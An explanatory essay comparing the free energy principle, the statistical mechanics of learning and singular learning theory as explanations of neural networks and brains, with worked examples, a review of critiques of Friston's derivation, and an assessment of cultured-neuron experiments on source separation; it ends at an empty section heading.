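# Free energy principle, statistical mechanics and singular learning theory as explanations of trained neural systems

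## What the three theories claim and the quantities they share

The free energy principle, the statistical mechanics of learning and singular learning theory are mathematical theories from physics and statistics that researchers use to explain brains and artificial neural networks. They developed mostly separately. Each describes a system with very many parts using a few summary numbers, one of which is called free energy.

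The free energy principle comes from theoretical neuroscience. Its central claim, as Millidge (2021) describes it in *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle*, is about self-organising systems that can be separated statistically from their environment and that keep themselves in a steady state away from equilibrium. Any such system is said to behave as if it minimised variational free energy, and so as if it inferred the hidden state of its environment. Active inference, an account of perception and action, grew out of this idea. Millidge calls the principle influential and controversial, and some of its claims grandiose.

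The statistical mechanics of learning treats a neural network roughly as a physicist treats a magnet. It averages over the microscopic detail and predicts a few overall quantities, such as the error rate. *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Learning* (Bahri, Kadmon and colleagues, 2020) reviews how the field has tried to use the physics of disordered magnets, jammed materials and chaos to explain what deep networks can compute, how information travels through them and why they work on new data.

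Singular learning theory belongs to Bayesian statistics, where learning means revising probabilities as data come in. In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, a 2024 interview on the AXRP podcast, Murfet, a mathematician, describes its assumptions as weak enough to cover neural networks, which break the assumptions of textbook statistics. The theory is mainly about the shape of the region of good solutions.

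### Networks and their parts

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers inside it, the parameters or weights. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, break a deep learning system into an architecture (the sequence of simple operations), a dataset, an objective and a learning rule. The objective, or loss, is one number for how badly the network does on the dataset. The usual learning rule is gradient descent. At each step a program computes the gradient, which points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and shifts every parameter a little the opposite way:

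new θ = old θ − η · ∇L(old θ)

Here θ stands for all the parameters, L for the loss and η for the step size, or learning rate. Most training runs estimate the gradient from a small random batch of examples, which is why the method is called "stochastic" gradient descent. The aim is generalisation, which means a low loss on new examples from the same source as the training data. A low training loss does not guarantee generalisation, because a large enough network can memorise its training examples.

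The transformer, the architecture behind ChatGPT and Claude, processes text in pieces called tokens (words or parts of words). At each token's position it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this stream and adds to it, using two kinds of component, attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). An attention head computes how relevant each position in the text is to the current one, then copies over a weighted mixture of information from those positions. An MLP handles each position separately. It expands the list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function and compresses the result. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), heads mainly route and combine information across positions, while MLPs often transform it and retrieve stored facts.

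Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out, component by component, how a trained network computes its output. They look for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to a concept, and circuits, which are sets of components that carry out a particular computation together. To show that a circuit is real, they change or remove a component's output and check whether the network's behaviour changes as expected. In the best-known example, the induction circuit, two attention heads let a transformer continue a pattern that occurred earlier in its input.

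Explanations of this kind tend to be long and incomplete. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. An analysis may find one causal pathway and miss others that serve the same function. Most circuit-finding methods explain the production of one token, but the behaviours people worry about unfold over many tokens. Barez and colleagues regard these as open problems rather than fundamental barriers, but add that even finding a correct, causally tested mechanism does not automatically give control over the behaviour.

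Simon and colleagues point out that an experimenter can record every weight, activation and gradient in an artificial network, so the obstacle to a theory is complexity rather than opacity. A brain, with its many types of cell, is both complex and hard to observe. Gases are complex too, but physicists found that pressure and temperature were enough for most purposes, without following each molecule. It is much less obvious whether anything like pressure exists for a system whose parts have different jobs.

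### Energy against the number of states

Suppose a system can be in any of several states z, each with an energy E(z). A Gibbs distribution, also called a Boltzmann distribution, gives each state a probability proportional to exp(−E(z)/T), where T is the temperature. To turn these weights into probabilities one divides by their sum, the partition function:

Z = Σ exp(−E(z)/T)

The free energy is F = −T log Z, or simply −log Z at temperature 1, with natural logarithms.

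For example, a system might have one state of energy 0 and a group of 100 states of energy 3. At temperature 1, the lone state has weight exp(0) = 1. Each state in the group has weight exp(−3), about 0.05, so the group's total weight is 4.98. Z is therefore 5.98, and the group holds 83% of the probability, although each of its states is about one-twentieth as probable as the lone state. Halving the temperature reduces the weight of each state in the group to exp(−6), the group's total weight to 0.25, and its share of the probability to 20%.

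The group's free energy is its energy minus T times the logarithm of the number of states. The logarithm of the number of equally likely states is their entropy, so this is the thermodynamic formula F = E − TS. The group's free energy is 3 − log 100 = −1.6 at temperature 1 and 3 − 0.5 · log 100 = 0.7 at temperature 0.5, while the lone state's is 0 at both temperatures. Whichever has the lower free energy is more probable, and the two are equally probable at T = 3/log 100, about 0.65.

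In a large system the changeover is abrupt, and physicists call such a jump a phase transition. If the group has 100^N states, each with energy 3N, its weight relative to the lone state is (100 · exp(−3/T))^N. With N = 100, the odds are about 390 to 1 in favour of the group at T = 0.66 and about 3,800 to 1 against it at T = 0.64.

In learning, the states are settings of a network's weights, and the energy is the training loss summed over n examples. More data then acts like a lower temperature. Suppose one setting fits best, and 100 cruder settings each have a loss 0.03 higher per example. The total gap is 3 after 100 examples and 6 after 200, which gives the same odds as the two temperatures above. The crude settings together hold 83% of the probability at 100 examples and 20% at 200, with an even split at about 154. Each crude setting is never more probable than the best one, but together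 they hold most of the probability at first because there are 100 of them.

At temperature 1, this Gibbs distribution is the Bayesian posterior, the distribution over weights given the data, if the loss is the negative log probability that the network assigns to the data and the weights have a prior distribution (their probabilities before any data). At other temperatures, it is a tempered posterior.

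One more quantity turns up in all three theories. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far a distribution q lies from a distribution p:

D(q‖p) = Σ q(z) log [q(z)/p(z)]

It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise, and swapping q and p generally changes its value.

### How the name reached three fields

Hermann von Helmholtz introduced free energy into thermodynamics in the nineteenth century, as the part of a system's energy that can do work. He also argued that perception matches sensory input against internal models of the world. Gottwald and Braun note in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) that he never connected the two ideas. Peter Dayan, Geoffrey Hinton, Radford Neal and Richard Zemel connected them in 1995 in a neural network they named the Helmholtz machine. The neuroscientist Karl Friston used the same free energy to interpret cortical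 responses in 2005, and by 2010 he was presenting its minimisation as a general principle of the brain.

The physics of learning is older. Simon and colleagues trace it to John Hopfield's work of 1982 and Elizabeth Gardner's of 1988. Hopfield gave a network of on–off neurons an energy that falls as the neurons update, with stored memories at its local minima. Gardner fixed the patterns and asked what volume of weight settings would store them. Singular learning theory began at the end of the 1990s, when the mathematician Sumio Watanabe brought algebraic geometry into Bayesian statistics. His 2009 book is the usual reference. Researchers interested in interpretability took up the theory only in the 2020s.

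### Three free energies

In statistical mechanics, the free energy is the −T log Z of the example. The variables summed over in Z depend on the question. For a Hopfield network, the sum runs over patterns of neural activity with the weights fixed, whereas in Gardner's problem it runs over the weights with the data fixed. Most later work on learning follows Gardner in summing over the weights.

Variational free energy concerns an observation x and its hidden causes z. It needs a generative model p(x, z), which gives the joint probability of causes and observations, and a trial distribution q(z), a guess about the causes:

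F(q) = Σ q(z) log [q(z)/p(x, z)] = −log p(x) + D(q‖p(z|x))

The term −log p(x) measures how improbable the observation is under the model. Since the divergence cannot be negative, F(q) is an upper bound on −log p(x), and the two are equal when q is the true posterior over causes. The bound is useful because computing p(x) means summing over every possible cause, which is often infeasible, whereas computing F(q) requires only q and the joint model.

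Gottwald and Braun use the example of a farmer who judges the soil by the harvest; the numbers here are made up. Good and poor soil are equally likely beforehand, and a good harvest has probability 0.9 on good soil and 0.3 on poor soil. A good harvest then has probability 0.6 overall, so its surprise, −log p(x), is 0.51. If the farmer sees a good harvest but still thinks both soils equally likely, F(q) is 0.65. If the farmer adopts the correct posterior, 75% for good soil, F(q) falls to its minimum of 0.51. The surprise of the harvest stays the same. Only action, such as adding fertiliser, could change what the farmer observes next year, and active inference goes beyond ordinary Bayesian statistics by including such action.

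Bayesian free energy averages over the parameters of a model. For n data points X₁, …, Xₙ and a prior π(θ),

Fₙ = −log ∫ π(θ) p(X₁|θ) ⋯ p(Xₙ|θ) dθ

A low value means that the model, averaged over all its parameter settings, gave the data a high probability. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, reviews the proof that for large n, up to smaller terms,

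Fₙ ≈ n · (loss at the best parameters) + λ log n

The first term rewards accuracy. In the second, λ describes how quickly good solutions become rare as the tolerance ε tightens. The share of the prior with expected loss within ε of the lowest shrinks roughly as ε^λ, so halving ε halves that share when λ is 1 and divides it by 32 when λ is 5. In a textbook ("regular") model with d parameters, λ is d/2 and the formula reduces to the Bayesian information criterion, a standard score for comparing models. Neural networks are not regular, because some changes to their weights don't change what they compute. For instance, doubling the weights into a common type of neuron and halving those out of it leaves the output unchanged. In such "singular" models, λ can be far below d/2.

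Watanabe also relates Bayesian free energy to generalisation. The expected loss on a new example equals the expected rise in free energy from n to n + 1 examples, and it exceeds the best possible loss by about λ/n. However, the model with the lowest free energy does not necessarily predict best. λ also cannot be determined from the architecture alone, because it depends on the unknown source of the data. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, shows that averaging the loss over a tempered posterior at temperature log n gives the same leading terms as Fₙ without requiring λ to be known.

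*Information-Theoretic Free Energy as Emotion Potential* (2020) treats the versions of free energy in physics, statistics and neuroscience as mathematically equivalent but different in approach and philosophy. Gottwald and Braun argue that the motivations are distinct and that the name survives mainly because the formulas look alike. The versions are algebraically equivalent. If the parameters take the place of the hidden causes and q ranges over all distributions, the minimum of variational free energy is Bayesian free energy. The physicist's version gives the same number if the energy is minus the log-likelihood, the temperature is 1, and the states are weighted by the prior.

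But those substitutions matter. A brain that adjusts its guess about the cause of one sound is minimising free energy over beliefs about that sound, which implies nothing about the volume of synaptic settings that would have done equally well. Practical variational methods also restrict q, often by treating the unknowns as independent, and Watanabe notes that in singular models the restricted minimum has a different coefficient of log n from the exact free energy. That coefficient is the central quantity in singular learning theory, so a theorem about one free energy does not automatically hold for another.

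Singular learning theory also does not directly describe an actual training run. It defines learning as the change in the posterior as data accumulate, whereas gradient descent follows a single path through the weights. Murfet told AXRP that applying the Bayesian results to gradient descent is not currently rigorously justified, and that even in the Bayesian process, the unknown smaller terms in the formula could prevent the predicted phase transitions. The 2022 review adds that its derivation can fail when a model is singular and no parameter setting exactly reproduces the source of the data. Both conditions presumably hold for every large language model.

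### What happens to the unlike parts

The free energy principle treats a mixture of parts as one system by defining a boundary around it, called a Markov blanket, and describing how the inside and outside influence each other across that boundary. The parts inside can include neurons, glands and transistors. The same equations can therefore describe a cell, a brain or a dish of cultured neurons, but they are uninformative about any particular part until a modeller supplies a generative model and proposes which part computes what.

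Statistical mechanics describes a large network with a few summary quantities, called order parameters, such as the overlap between the network's weights and those of a target network. The theorist treats the initial weights or the data as random, averages over them (the replica method is one way to do this), and lets the network become very large. This works better for a layer of ten thousand similar neurons than for a dozen attention heads that each do something different, although a theorist can give each layer or type of component its own order parameter, which means tracking more of them.

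Singular learning theory can treat the parts of a trained network separately. When restricted to one head, the local learning coefficient measures how quickly the loss gets worse as that head's weights vary and the rest of the network stays fixed. This puts a head and an MLP on the same scale even though they compute different things. The coefficient does not identify the computation, so two heads with the same coefficient may do unrelated jobs. Singular learning theory is the closest of the three approaches to interpretability, and Simon and colleagues describe the research programme around it as having grown out of the interpretability community.

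### What would count as success

Any distribution that gives every state a positive probability is a Gibbs distribution at temperature 1 if the energy of a state is defined as minus the logarithm of its probability, so writing down a free energy is easy. Gottwald and Braun similarly point out that variational free energy is one of many error measures with the same minimum, so saying only that a system minimises it is about as informative as saying that some number minimises a squared error. The theorist gives the claim content by specifying beforehand the generative model, the randomness to average over, or the loss and the prior.

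How strongly a result supports a theory depends on how the theory was used. Sometimes the theory redescribed a result that experimenters already had, which can be illuminating but is weak evidence, because a flexible enough framework can also accommodate the opposite result. A prediction is stronger evidence if the theorist fixed it before the measurement and it could have been wrong. The most demanding test is an intervention, in which someone uses the theory to choose a change to the network, its training data or its surroundings, and checks whether the change has the intended effect. Simon and colleagues similarly say that a future theory of deep learning should make predictions that simple, repeatable measurements can check, be useful to engineers, and make its limits explicit.

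A simpler explanation may account for any of these successes. If an ordinary reinforcement learner plays the game as well as an active inference agent, the result does not favour the free energy principle. If the loss curve or a plain parameter count reveals a change in a network as early as the learning coefficient does, the geometry has added little. Each theory has to be compared with the best simple alternative on the same system, and many papers do not make this comparison.

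## Does every system with a boundary infer its surroundings?

The free energy principle is a claim about noisy dynamical systems in general, meaning sets of quantities that influence one another over time and are subject to random disturbances. The modeller divides the quantities into external ones, internal ones and a blanket between them. The blanket often consists of sensory variables, which carry influence inwards, and active variables, which carry it outwards. Karl Friston's *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) sets out at length the argument that the internal variables behave as if they inferred the external ones. He and others have revised the argument several times.

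### The argument on three beads

Three beads sit in a row in a warm fluid. Identical springs join neighbouring beads, and one more spring at each end joins the chain to a wall. Let e, b and i be the displacements of the external, blanket and internal beads from their resting places. In suitable units, the energy in the springs is

E = ½[e² + (e − b)² + (b − i)² + i²] = e² + b² + i² − eb − bi

The argument begins with a steady state. The fluid jostles the beads and the springs pull them back, so after a while the probability of each arrangement stops changing. At temperature 1 this is the Gibbs distribution for E, here a Gaussian in three variables with the following precision matrix (the inverse of the matrix of variances and covariances):

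| | e | b | i |
|---|---|---|---|
| e | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| b | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| i | 0 | −1 | 2 |

The argument also requires a Markov blanket, and the zeros in the corners of the precision matrix show that the chain has one. A zero in a Gaussian's precision matrix means that two variables are independent given all the others. The two end beads have a correlation of 1/3 because both are connected to the middle bead, but once the middle bead's position b is known, the position of one end bead carries no information about the other.

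The only terms in the energy that involve i are i² − bi. With b fixed, these equal (i − b/2)² minus a constant, so the internal bead's position has mean b/2 and variance ½. The external bead enters the energy in the same way, so its mean position is also b/2. We can therefore work out the external bead's mean position from the internal bead's. For example, if the middle bead is at 2, both end beads have a mean position of 1.

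The last step is to call this a belief. Let the internal bead's position stand for the mean μ of a guess q(e) about the external bead, with variance ½. The variational free energy of the guess is

F(μ) = −log p(b) + (μ − b/2)²

The free energy F is lowest at μ = b/2, where the guess equals the true posterior. The springs move the internal bead at a rate b − 2i, which is minus the slope of F at μ = i. Apart from the random kicks, the internal bead therefore moves in the direction that lowers F, even though it never touches the bead that the guess is about.

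However, nothing in the chain learns. The springs keep their stiffness, and the "generative model" is the steady-state distribution of the whole chain, which no bead stores. The external bead obeys the same equation, so the surroundings infer the system in the same sense. The internal bead also gives little information about e. Observing it reduces the variance of e only from 0.75 to 0.67, while observing the middle bead reduces it to 0.5.

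Describing the system as performing "inference" here adds no predictions to those of the spring equations, but it translates the mechanics into statistics. That could still be useful for a system too complicated to solve directly, if a few summary statistics were easier to follow than all the parts. But the translation has to be possible for systems more lifelike than beads on springs, which were chosen because every step works.

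### Testing the steps

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, found that the literature had used more than one definition of a blanket. One definition is about wiring and requires that the inside and the outside influence each other only through the blanket. Another is statistical and requires that they be independent once the blanket's present state is known. A system can meet either definition without meeting the other.

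A change to the beads shows why. Suppose the middle bead still pulls on the end beads, but they no longer pull on it, and everything else stays the same. (Passive springs can't do this, but parts with their own power supply can.) All influence still passes through b, yet the end beads now have a correlation of 1/17 even given b. They stay correlated because the middle bead's earlier positions pushed both of them the same way, and its present position doesn't determine those earlier ones. In the original chain, the pull of the end beads on the middle one exactly cancels this effect.

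Biehl and colleagues also gave a counterexample to the lemma at the centre of the original argument. They noticed that newer versions had changed the belief to depend on the average internal state for a given blanket state, and so on the blanket alone. This is odd for a belief that is supposed to belong to the inside. In the chain, a middle bead at 2 sets the belief at 1, whether the internal bead is at 1, 0 or −3.

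Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, worked through the whole argument for weakly coupled linear systems. These are the simplest systems that can stay out of equilibrium, as living things do while energy flows through them. They assumed a steady state and a wiring rule under which external variables do not act directly on active or internal ones, and internal variables do not act directly on sensory or external ones. They then checked whether the remaining conditions held.

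The Markov blanket held only to a first approximation. At the next order of approximation, the inside and outside were generally statistically linked, for the same reason as in the altered bead chain. The link was absent in a few special layouts, such as a ring in which each part influences only the next, but stronger coupling would generally restore it there too.

The condition on circulating motion was harder to meet. Motion in a steady state has two components. One runs towards more probable states and offsets the spreading that noise causes. The other, called solenoidal flow, circulates among equally probable states. The argument connects the average motion with free energy only if this circulation does not couple the external, sensory, active and internal parts to one another. Aguilera and colleagues found that an active variable that affects the environment creates such a coupling unless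 the environment affects it equally, which the wiring rule forbids. The same is true of a sensory variable that affects an internal one. This leaves a chain running from external to sensory to active to internal, with each link equally strong in both directions. In such a chain, sensory signals reach the internal part only through the active part, as if signals from an animal's eyes could reach its brain only through its muscles.

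The map from average internal states to average external states held up better, and exists in a broad class of linear systems. But it does not require a Markov blanket. Many other variables could link the two averages in the same way, so finding such a map is not evidence of a boundary.

In their view, the most serious problem was a confusion between two rates. The first is the average rate at which a variable moves, over all the occasions when the blanket is in a given state. The second is the rate at which the variable's average position changes as the blanket moves. In the bead chain, the springs' average pull on the internal bead is zero for every value of b, because the pulls balance at the bead's average position, b/2. But that average position moves whenever the middle bead moves. The individual bead does slide down the free energy, as shown earlier, but the published argument was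 about the most likely states, and it equated the two rates.

Aguilera and colleagues simulated systems of six variables (two external, two internal, one sensory and one active) with random couplings of ±0.1. The trajectory computed from the average flow wandered like a random walk, unlike the true one. Even very small noise made the two diverge. At first order in the coupling, they agreed only when there was no noise and the agent sensed its environment without affecting it. In another example, a two-variable system spiralled in towards its resting point while the average flow pointed away from it.

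Friston, Lancelot Da Costa and Thomas Parr had already offered a weaker reading in a 2021 reply to Biehl and colleagues. On this reading, the system looks as if it is performing inference only on average, much as neuroscientists average many responses to the same stimulus before interpreting them. Aguilera and colleagues replied that a population may maximise fitness on average, but this is little help in predicting what one animal will do next, which depends on its own history. Their spiral example strengthens the objection, because the average flow there gives the wrong direction.

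The published comments on their paper conceded a good deal. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, welcomed the critique and the ambiguity it had exposed, but argued that it mishandled the relation between surprise and variational free energy. *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets* (2022) examined when sparse coupling produces a blanket. Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, called the derivations largely correct but not fatal to the principle. He accepted that the version based on steady-state probabilities is unsuited to certain simple systems, and conjectured that a version based on paths would restore the principle's explanatory power.

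Friston and his collaborators have since developed the path version, which does not need a steady state. It assigns probabilities to whole trajectories, so that the trajectory of the internal variables represents a belief about the external trajectory over the same period. This addresses the complaint that the older argument discarded a system's history, but it is a different argument with its own conditions to check. Friston's original steps do not establish that any system with a blanket and a steady state performs inference, and they fail for most linear systems. Aguilera and his co-authors expect nonlinear systems to fare worse, though they left that open, and some approximate results on chaotic oscillators suggest the opposite.

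### Whose model is it?

Even a flawless derivation would not settle what the blanket and the belief are. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues distinguish two meanings of the blanket. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term for a set of variables in a statistical model that, once known, make all the others irrelevant to predicting a chosen one. This blanket is a convenience for the person doing the calculation. In Friston's work it has become a real boundary, such as a cell membrane, between an agent and its world. Bruineberg and colleagues argue that the mathematics of the first does not establish the second, which needs additional philosophical premises.

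I see no answer to this objection in the bead example. In a chain of ten beads, each of the eight beads between the ends is a blanket, because it separates the beads on its left from those on its right. The probabilities don't distinguish any one of the eight as the edge of a thing.

Van Es (2020), in *Living models or life modelled?*, argues that the theory's models are instruments scientists use to understand organisms, and that it is a mistake to assume that organisms use them too. Alex Gomez-Marin, in *Making life & mind as clear as possible, but not clearer*, worries that metaphors turned into mathematics can end up as metaphysics. Stoffregen and Heath (2022), in *Against free energy, for direct perception*, go further and question whether perception requires inference at all. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022), in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, reply that it is itself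 a fallacy to accuse the theory of confusing a map with the territory.

In *The Physics of 'As If'*, a response to Michael Kirchhoff's book *The Idealized Mind*, Friston says that a brain behaves as if it were making sense of its input under a generative model. He means this as a mathematical equivalence, which people can interpret in more than one way. He compares it with how an astronomer can describe the moon's motion exactly by treating it as a sphere with a position and a velocity, although someone who wants to land there needs to know about the craters. In the same way, he holds, inference exactly describes neural dynamics at a suitable scale, that of whole populations of neurons.

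This reading answers the objection that beads have no beliefs, because it doesn't attribute beliefs to them in the ordinary sense. But the comparison with the moon still needs to be justified. Astronomers can check the sphere against the moon's recorded orbit. For a brain, researchers would have to find a scale at which the required conditions hold and show that the resulting description predicts its activity.

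### Can the principle be false?

Proponents make mathematical, empirical and general claims, and much of the disagreement comes from confusing them. For example, it is a mathematical claim that a system meeting certain conditions behaves as if it minimised free energy, and a proof or a counterexample settles it. One empirical claim is that a particular region of cortex predicts its input and passes on the errors, and experiments can count against it. One general claim is that everything alive is best understood as minimising free energy, and it is hard to say what would settle it.

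People tend to treat support for one kind of claim as support for the others. Aguilera and colleagues observe that theories of inference in neurons, bacteria and plants draw much of their intellectual and rhetorical support from the core mathematics, though they do not depend on it entirely. If the proof has a gap, a theory of the cortex could still be true, but there is one less reason to expect it to be true before testing it.

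Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher with a background in physics, criticized the general claim in a 2023 blog post, *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*. He calls the principle an unfalsifiable tautology and notes that some of its proponents agree. Every proved theorem is a tautology in this sense, but a theorem can still be useful. Physicists can hardly avoid using Noether's theorem, which derives a conservation law from each continuous symmetry of the laws of physics. Byrnes objects that he has yet to see a concrete claim about the brain's algorithms that is easier to discuss with the free energy principle than without it.

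Byrnes's main example is a thermostat. One can describe it as "predicting" a constant temperature and using the heater to make the prediction come true. But suppose the switch is a little sticky, or two thermostats must both call for heat before the heater comes on, or the heater can start only once an hour. An engineer who thinks of the thermostat as an ordinary feedback controller can easily work out what happens. Byrnes bets that someone who thinks in terms of predictions would struggle. He adds that describing both as "predicting" obscures the difference between a thermostat and a weather-forecasting computer, which builds an explicit model and produces a signal now that approximates a later one.

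A commenter under Byrnes's post parodied his argument by saying that Hamiltonian mechanics, a general reformulation of the laws of motion, is also nearly a tautology, applies to atoms and stars alike, and is often less intuitive than thinking about particles in space. Byrnes replied that anyone who works on practical physics problems ends up needing Hamiltonian mechanics, and that nobody would say stars burn hydrogen "as a consequence of Hamiltonian mechanics", because hydrogen burning is a further fact about stars. Yet papers on free energy say that an agent must learn a model of its environment in order to minimise free energy. An organism in a perfectly uniform environment would have nothing to learn, but the principle would still apply to it, just as it applies to the beads.

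The more interesting defence in that discussion was that the principle is meant to define an agent precisely, in terms of physics. On this view, the definition would not be true or false, but the attempt could still be valuable, because formal definitions can expose contradictions in ideas that seemed obvious, as happened with sets at the start of the twentieth century. The same commenter granted that the principle seems to add very little to reinforcement learning, the standard framework in which an agent learns from reward, and said that its proponents care more about how mind arises from matter. Byrnes said he would be interested in a definition that counted him as an agent but not a rock or a flame. He would then try to restate it without mentioning free energy, and he doubted that the principle would be necessary.

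The usual philosophical defence of the free energy principle is that we should expect to falsify only particular models built with it, not the principle itself. In *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022), Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues also compare it to Noether's theorem. Similarly, physicists use the principle of least action to derive equations for a pendulum or a planet, then test those equations rather than the principle on its own.

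This defence is sound, but it limits how much the success of a model built with the principle can count in the principle's favour. The credit belongs mostly to the model's particular assumptions, and the principle deserves a share only if it led someone to assumptions they would otherwise have missed. Byrnes does not object to the hypothesis that the cortex performs approximate Bayesian inference, because that hypothesis might be wrong, and experimenters have tested such hypotheses on neurons grown in a dish.

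## Cultured neurons that separate signals and play Pong

Cortical neurons from an embryo grow new connections in a dish and start firing on their own within a few weeks. Electrodes in the floor of the dish can send pulses to the cells and record their spikes, the brief electrical signals that neurons send one another. Because the experimenters generate the patterns of pulses, they know exactly what caused the culture's input, which they rarely know with an animal. Takuya Isomura's group in Japan tested whether such cultures can separate two mixed signals. Brett Kagan's team at the company Cortical Labs in Melbourne connected cultures to a version of the arcade game Pong. Friston co-authored both studies.

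### From firing rates to free energy

Nobody can test the free energy principle on a culture without first saying what the cells' firing and synapses stand for. Isomura and Friston proposed an answer in 2020, which Isomura, Kotani and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks*, restated and tested. They start from a standard simplified neuron, whose activity x lies between 0 and 1:

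rate of change of x ∝ −log[x/(1 − x)] + W·o + h

Here o is a list of inputs, each 1 (a pulse) or 0 (no pulse), and W is the list of synaptic strengths. The term h sets how readily the neuron fires without input. Isomura and colleagues call it the firing threshold, although a higher h makes firing easier.

The right-hand side is minus the slope of a cost function, which one can recover by integrating over x. To write it down, they split W into W₁ − W₀ and h into h₁ − h₀, where the terms with subscript 1 favour firing and those with subscript 0 favour silence. At each moment the cost is

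L = x·[log x − W₁·o − h₁] + (1 − x)·[log(1 − x) − W₀·o − h₀]

Now take a Bayesian observer who sees the same pulses and wants to know whether a hidden source is on. Let D be the prior probability that it is on and s the observer's current probability. The variational free energy is

F = s·[log s − log p(o|on) − log D] + (1 − s)·[log(1 − s) − log p(o|off) − log(1 − D)]

The two expressions have the same form, and they are equal if x = s, W₁·o + h₁ = log p(o|on) + log D, and the corresponding terms for "off" also match. This requires h₁ to have two parts. The first is a constant, φ₁ = log D. The second is the sum of log(1 − Ŵ₁) over the inputs, which makes the neuron harder to fire as its synapses strengthen. Here Ŵ₁ is W₁ mapped to between 0 and 1 by the sigmoid function, so it can stand for the probability that an input pulses when the source is on.

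| Neuron model | Bayesian inference |
|---|---|
| Activity x | Probability that the source is on, given the input |
| Synaptic strengths W | Learned estimate of how often each input pulses when the source is on or off |
| Threshold factor φ | Logarithm of the prior probability of the source |
| Starting synaptic strengths, weighted by their resistance to change | Prior belief about how the sources drive the inputs |
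| Cost function L | Variational free energy F |

For example, suppose each of two inputs pulses with probability 0.75 when the source is on and 0.25 when it is off. With a prior of 0.5, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.9 that the source is on if both inputs pulse and 0.1 if neither does. In the neuron model, each synapse has strength 2 log 3, about 2.2, and h is −2.2. Two pulses bring the total input, including h, to 2.2, and the activity settles at 0.9. Raising the prior to 0.8 adds log 4, about 1.4, to h. The activity is then 0.97 after two pulses and 0.31 after none, so the neuron is substantially active even when neither input pulses. A drug that makes neurons more excitable should have a similar effect.

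Changing the synapses so as to lower the same cost gives a rule for learning:

change in W₁ ∝ average of x·(o − Ŵ₁)

While the neuron is active, this rule strengthens the synapses from inputs that have just pulsed and weakens the others. A synapse stops changing when Ŵ₁ equals the share of the neuron's activity that coincided with a pulse from that input. The Bayesian observer also learns from coincidences, by counting how often each input pulsed while the source was probably on. After many observations, the remaining differences between the two cost functions become negligible.

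This rewriting is not evidence about neurons, because any system that minimises a cost function under uncertainty can be described as performing Bayesian inference under some model. Isomura and colleagues cite this result from statistics, called the complete class theorem, and accept that finding such a description would not validate the free energy principle. They therefore tried to predict how cultures would change.

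### Two sources and 32 electrodes

The group spread about half a million cells from the cortex of rat embryos over a dish with 64 electrodes and chose 32 of these at random to deliver pulses. Every second, a computer switched each of two hidden sources on or off at random. Sixteen electrodes copied source 1 with probability 75% and source 2 with probability 25%, and the other sixteen did the reverse. The task is similar to separating two speakers' voices using microphones that each pick up both. Each session had 256 patterns followed by about four minutes of rest. The group ran 100 sessions with the same sequence over about 14 hours.

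They ran 30 drug-free experiments on 21 cultures. Most of the recordings came from an earlier study, *Cultured Cortical Neurons Can Perform Blind Source Separation* (Isomura, Kotani and Jimbo, 2015). *In vitro neural networks minimise variational free energy* (Isomura and Friston, 2018) had also compared neuronal responses in a culture with those of an ideal Bayesian observer.

The researchers counted spikes between 10 and 30 milliseconds after each pulse, because most directly triggered spikes come earlier. In an average experiment, 17 electrodes recorded a preference for source 1, 15 for source 2 and about 12 for neither. Over the sessions, the cells near the first two groups of electrodes became more selective, although they received no labels identifying the sources. They fired more when their preferred source was on than when it was off. A drug that blocks NMDA receptors, on which much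 synaptic change depends, reduced the effect in nine cultures, so some of the selectivity probably came from synaptic changes.

To test the role of the prior, the group treated six cultures with bicuculline, which blocks receptors for the inhibitory transmitter GABA, and seven with diazepam, which strengthens GABA's effect. The average response was 3.7 spikes per stimulus with bicuculline, 3.0 without drugs and 2.3 with diazepam. In simulations, the model learned to separate the sources when its prior was the correct value of 0.5, but a prior of 0.8 or 0.2 disrupted its learning. Both drugs also made the real cultures less selective.

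On its own, this is weak evidence that excitability encodes a prior. Many theories would predict worse learning when a drug pushes neurons out of their usual range in either direction. Isomura and colleagues also estimated the prior directly from a culture's average activity, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, so a drug that raises this average raises the estimated prior by definition.

Forecasting how the cultures would learn was a harder test. For each culture, the group estimated the threshold factors and initial synaptic strengths from the first 10 sessions. For the remaining 90, the model responded to the known pulses and updated its own synapses, with no correction from new recordings. The error in the synaptic strengths stayed below 4% through the last session, and the group reports predicting more than 80% of the neuronal responses in session 100. In four cultures they removed the mixing,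 so that each electrode copied one source, and in another four they mixed the sources equally. The estimated synapses again moved downhill on the new free energy landscape, and free energy fell faster when the sources were unmixed.

The 4% error should be interpreted cautiously. The group calculated the "observed" synaptic strengths from the recorded responses rather than measuring them directly, using the values at which the model's own learning rule would stop changing them. The error is also relative to the total size of the strengths, and even in a culture that had learned nothing, they would all be about 0.5 on the scale from 0 to 1. If a culture's strengths had moved a little over a third of the way from 0.5 to their ideal values, a forecast of no learning would also have had an error of about 4%. Strengths frozen at their values after session 10 would have made a better baseline. The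 forecasts also correlated strongly with the estimated strengths, but frozen strengths might have done so too.

The responses are more direct evidence, but this forecast also relied partly on later data. The researchers grouped the electrodes by their average preference over all 100 sessions, then averaged the responses within each group, which favours electrodes whose preference happened to grow. The sequence of pulses never changed, so the forecast did not show whether a culture could separate the same sources in a new sequence.

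### Would a Hebbian rule have predicted the same?

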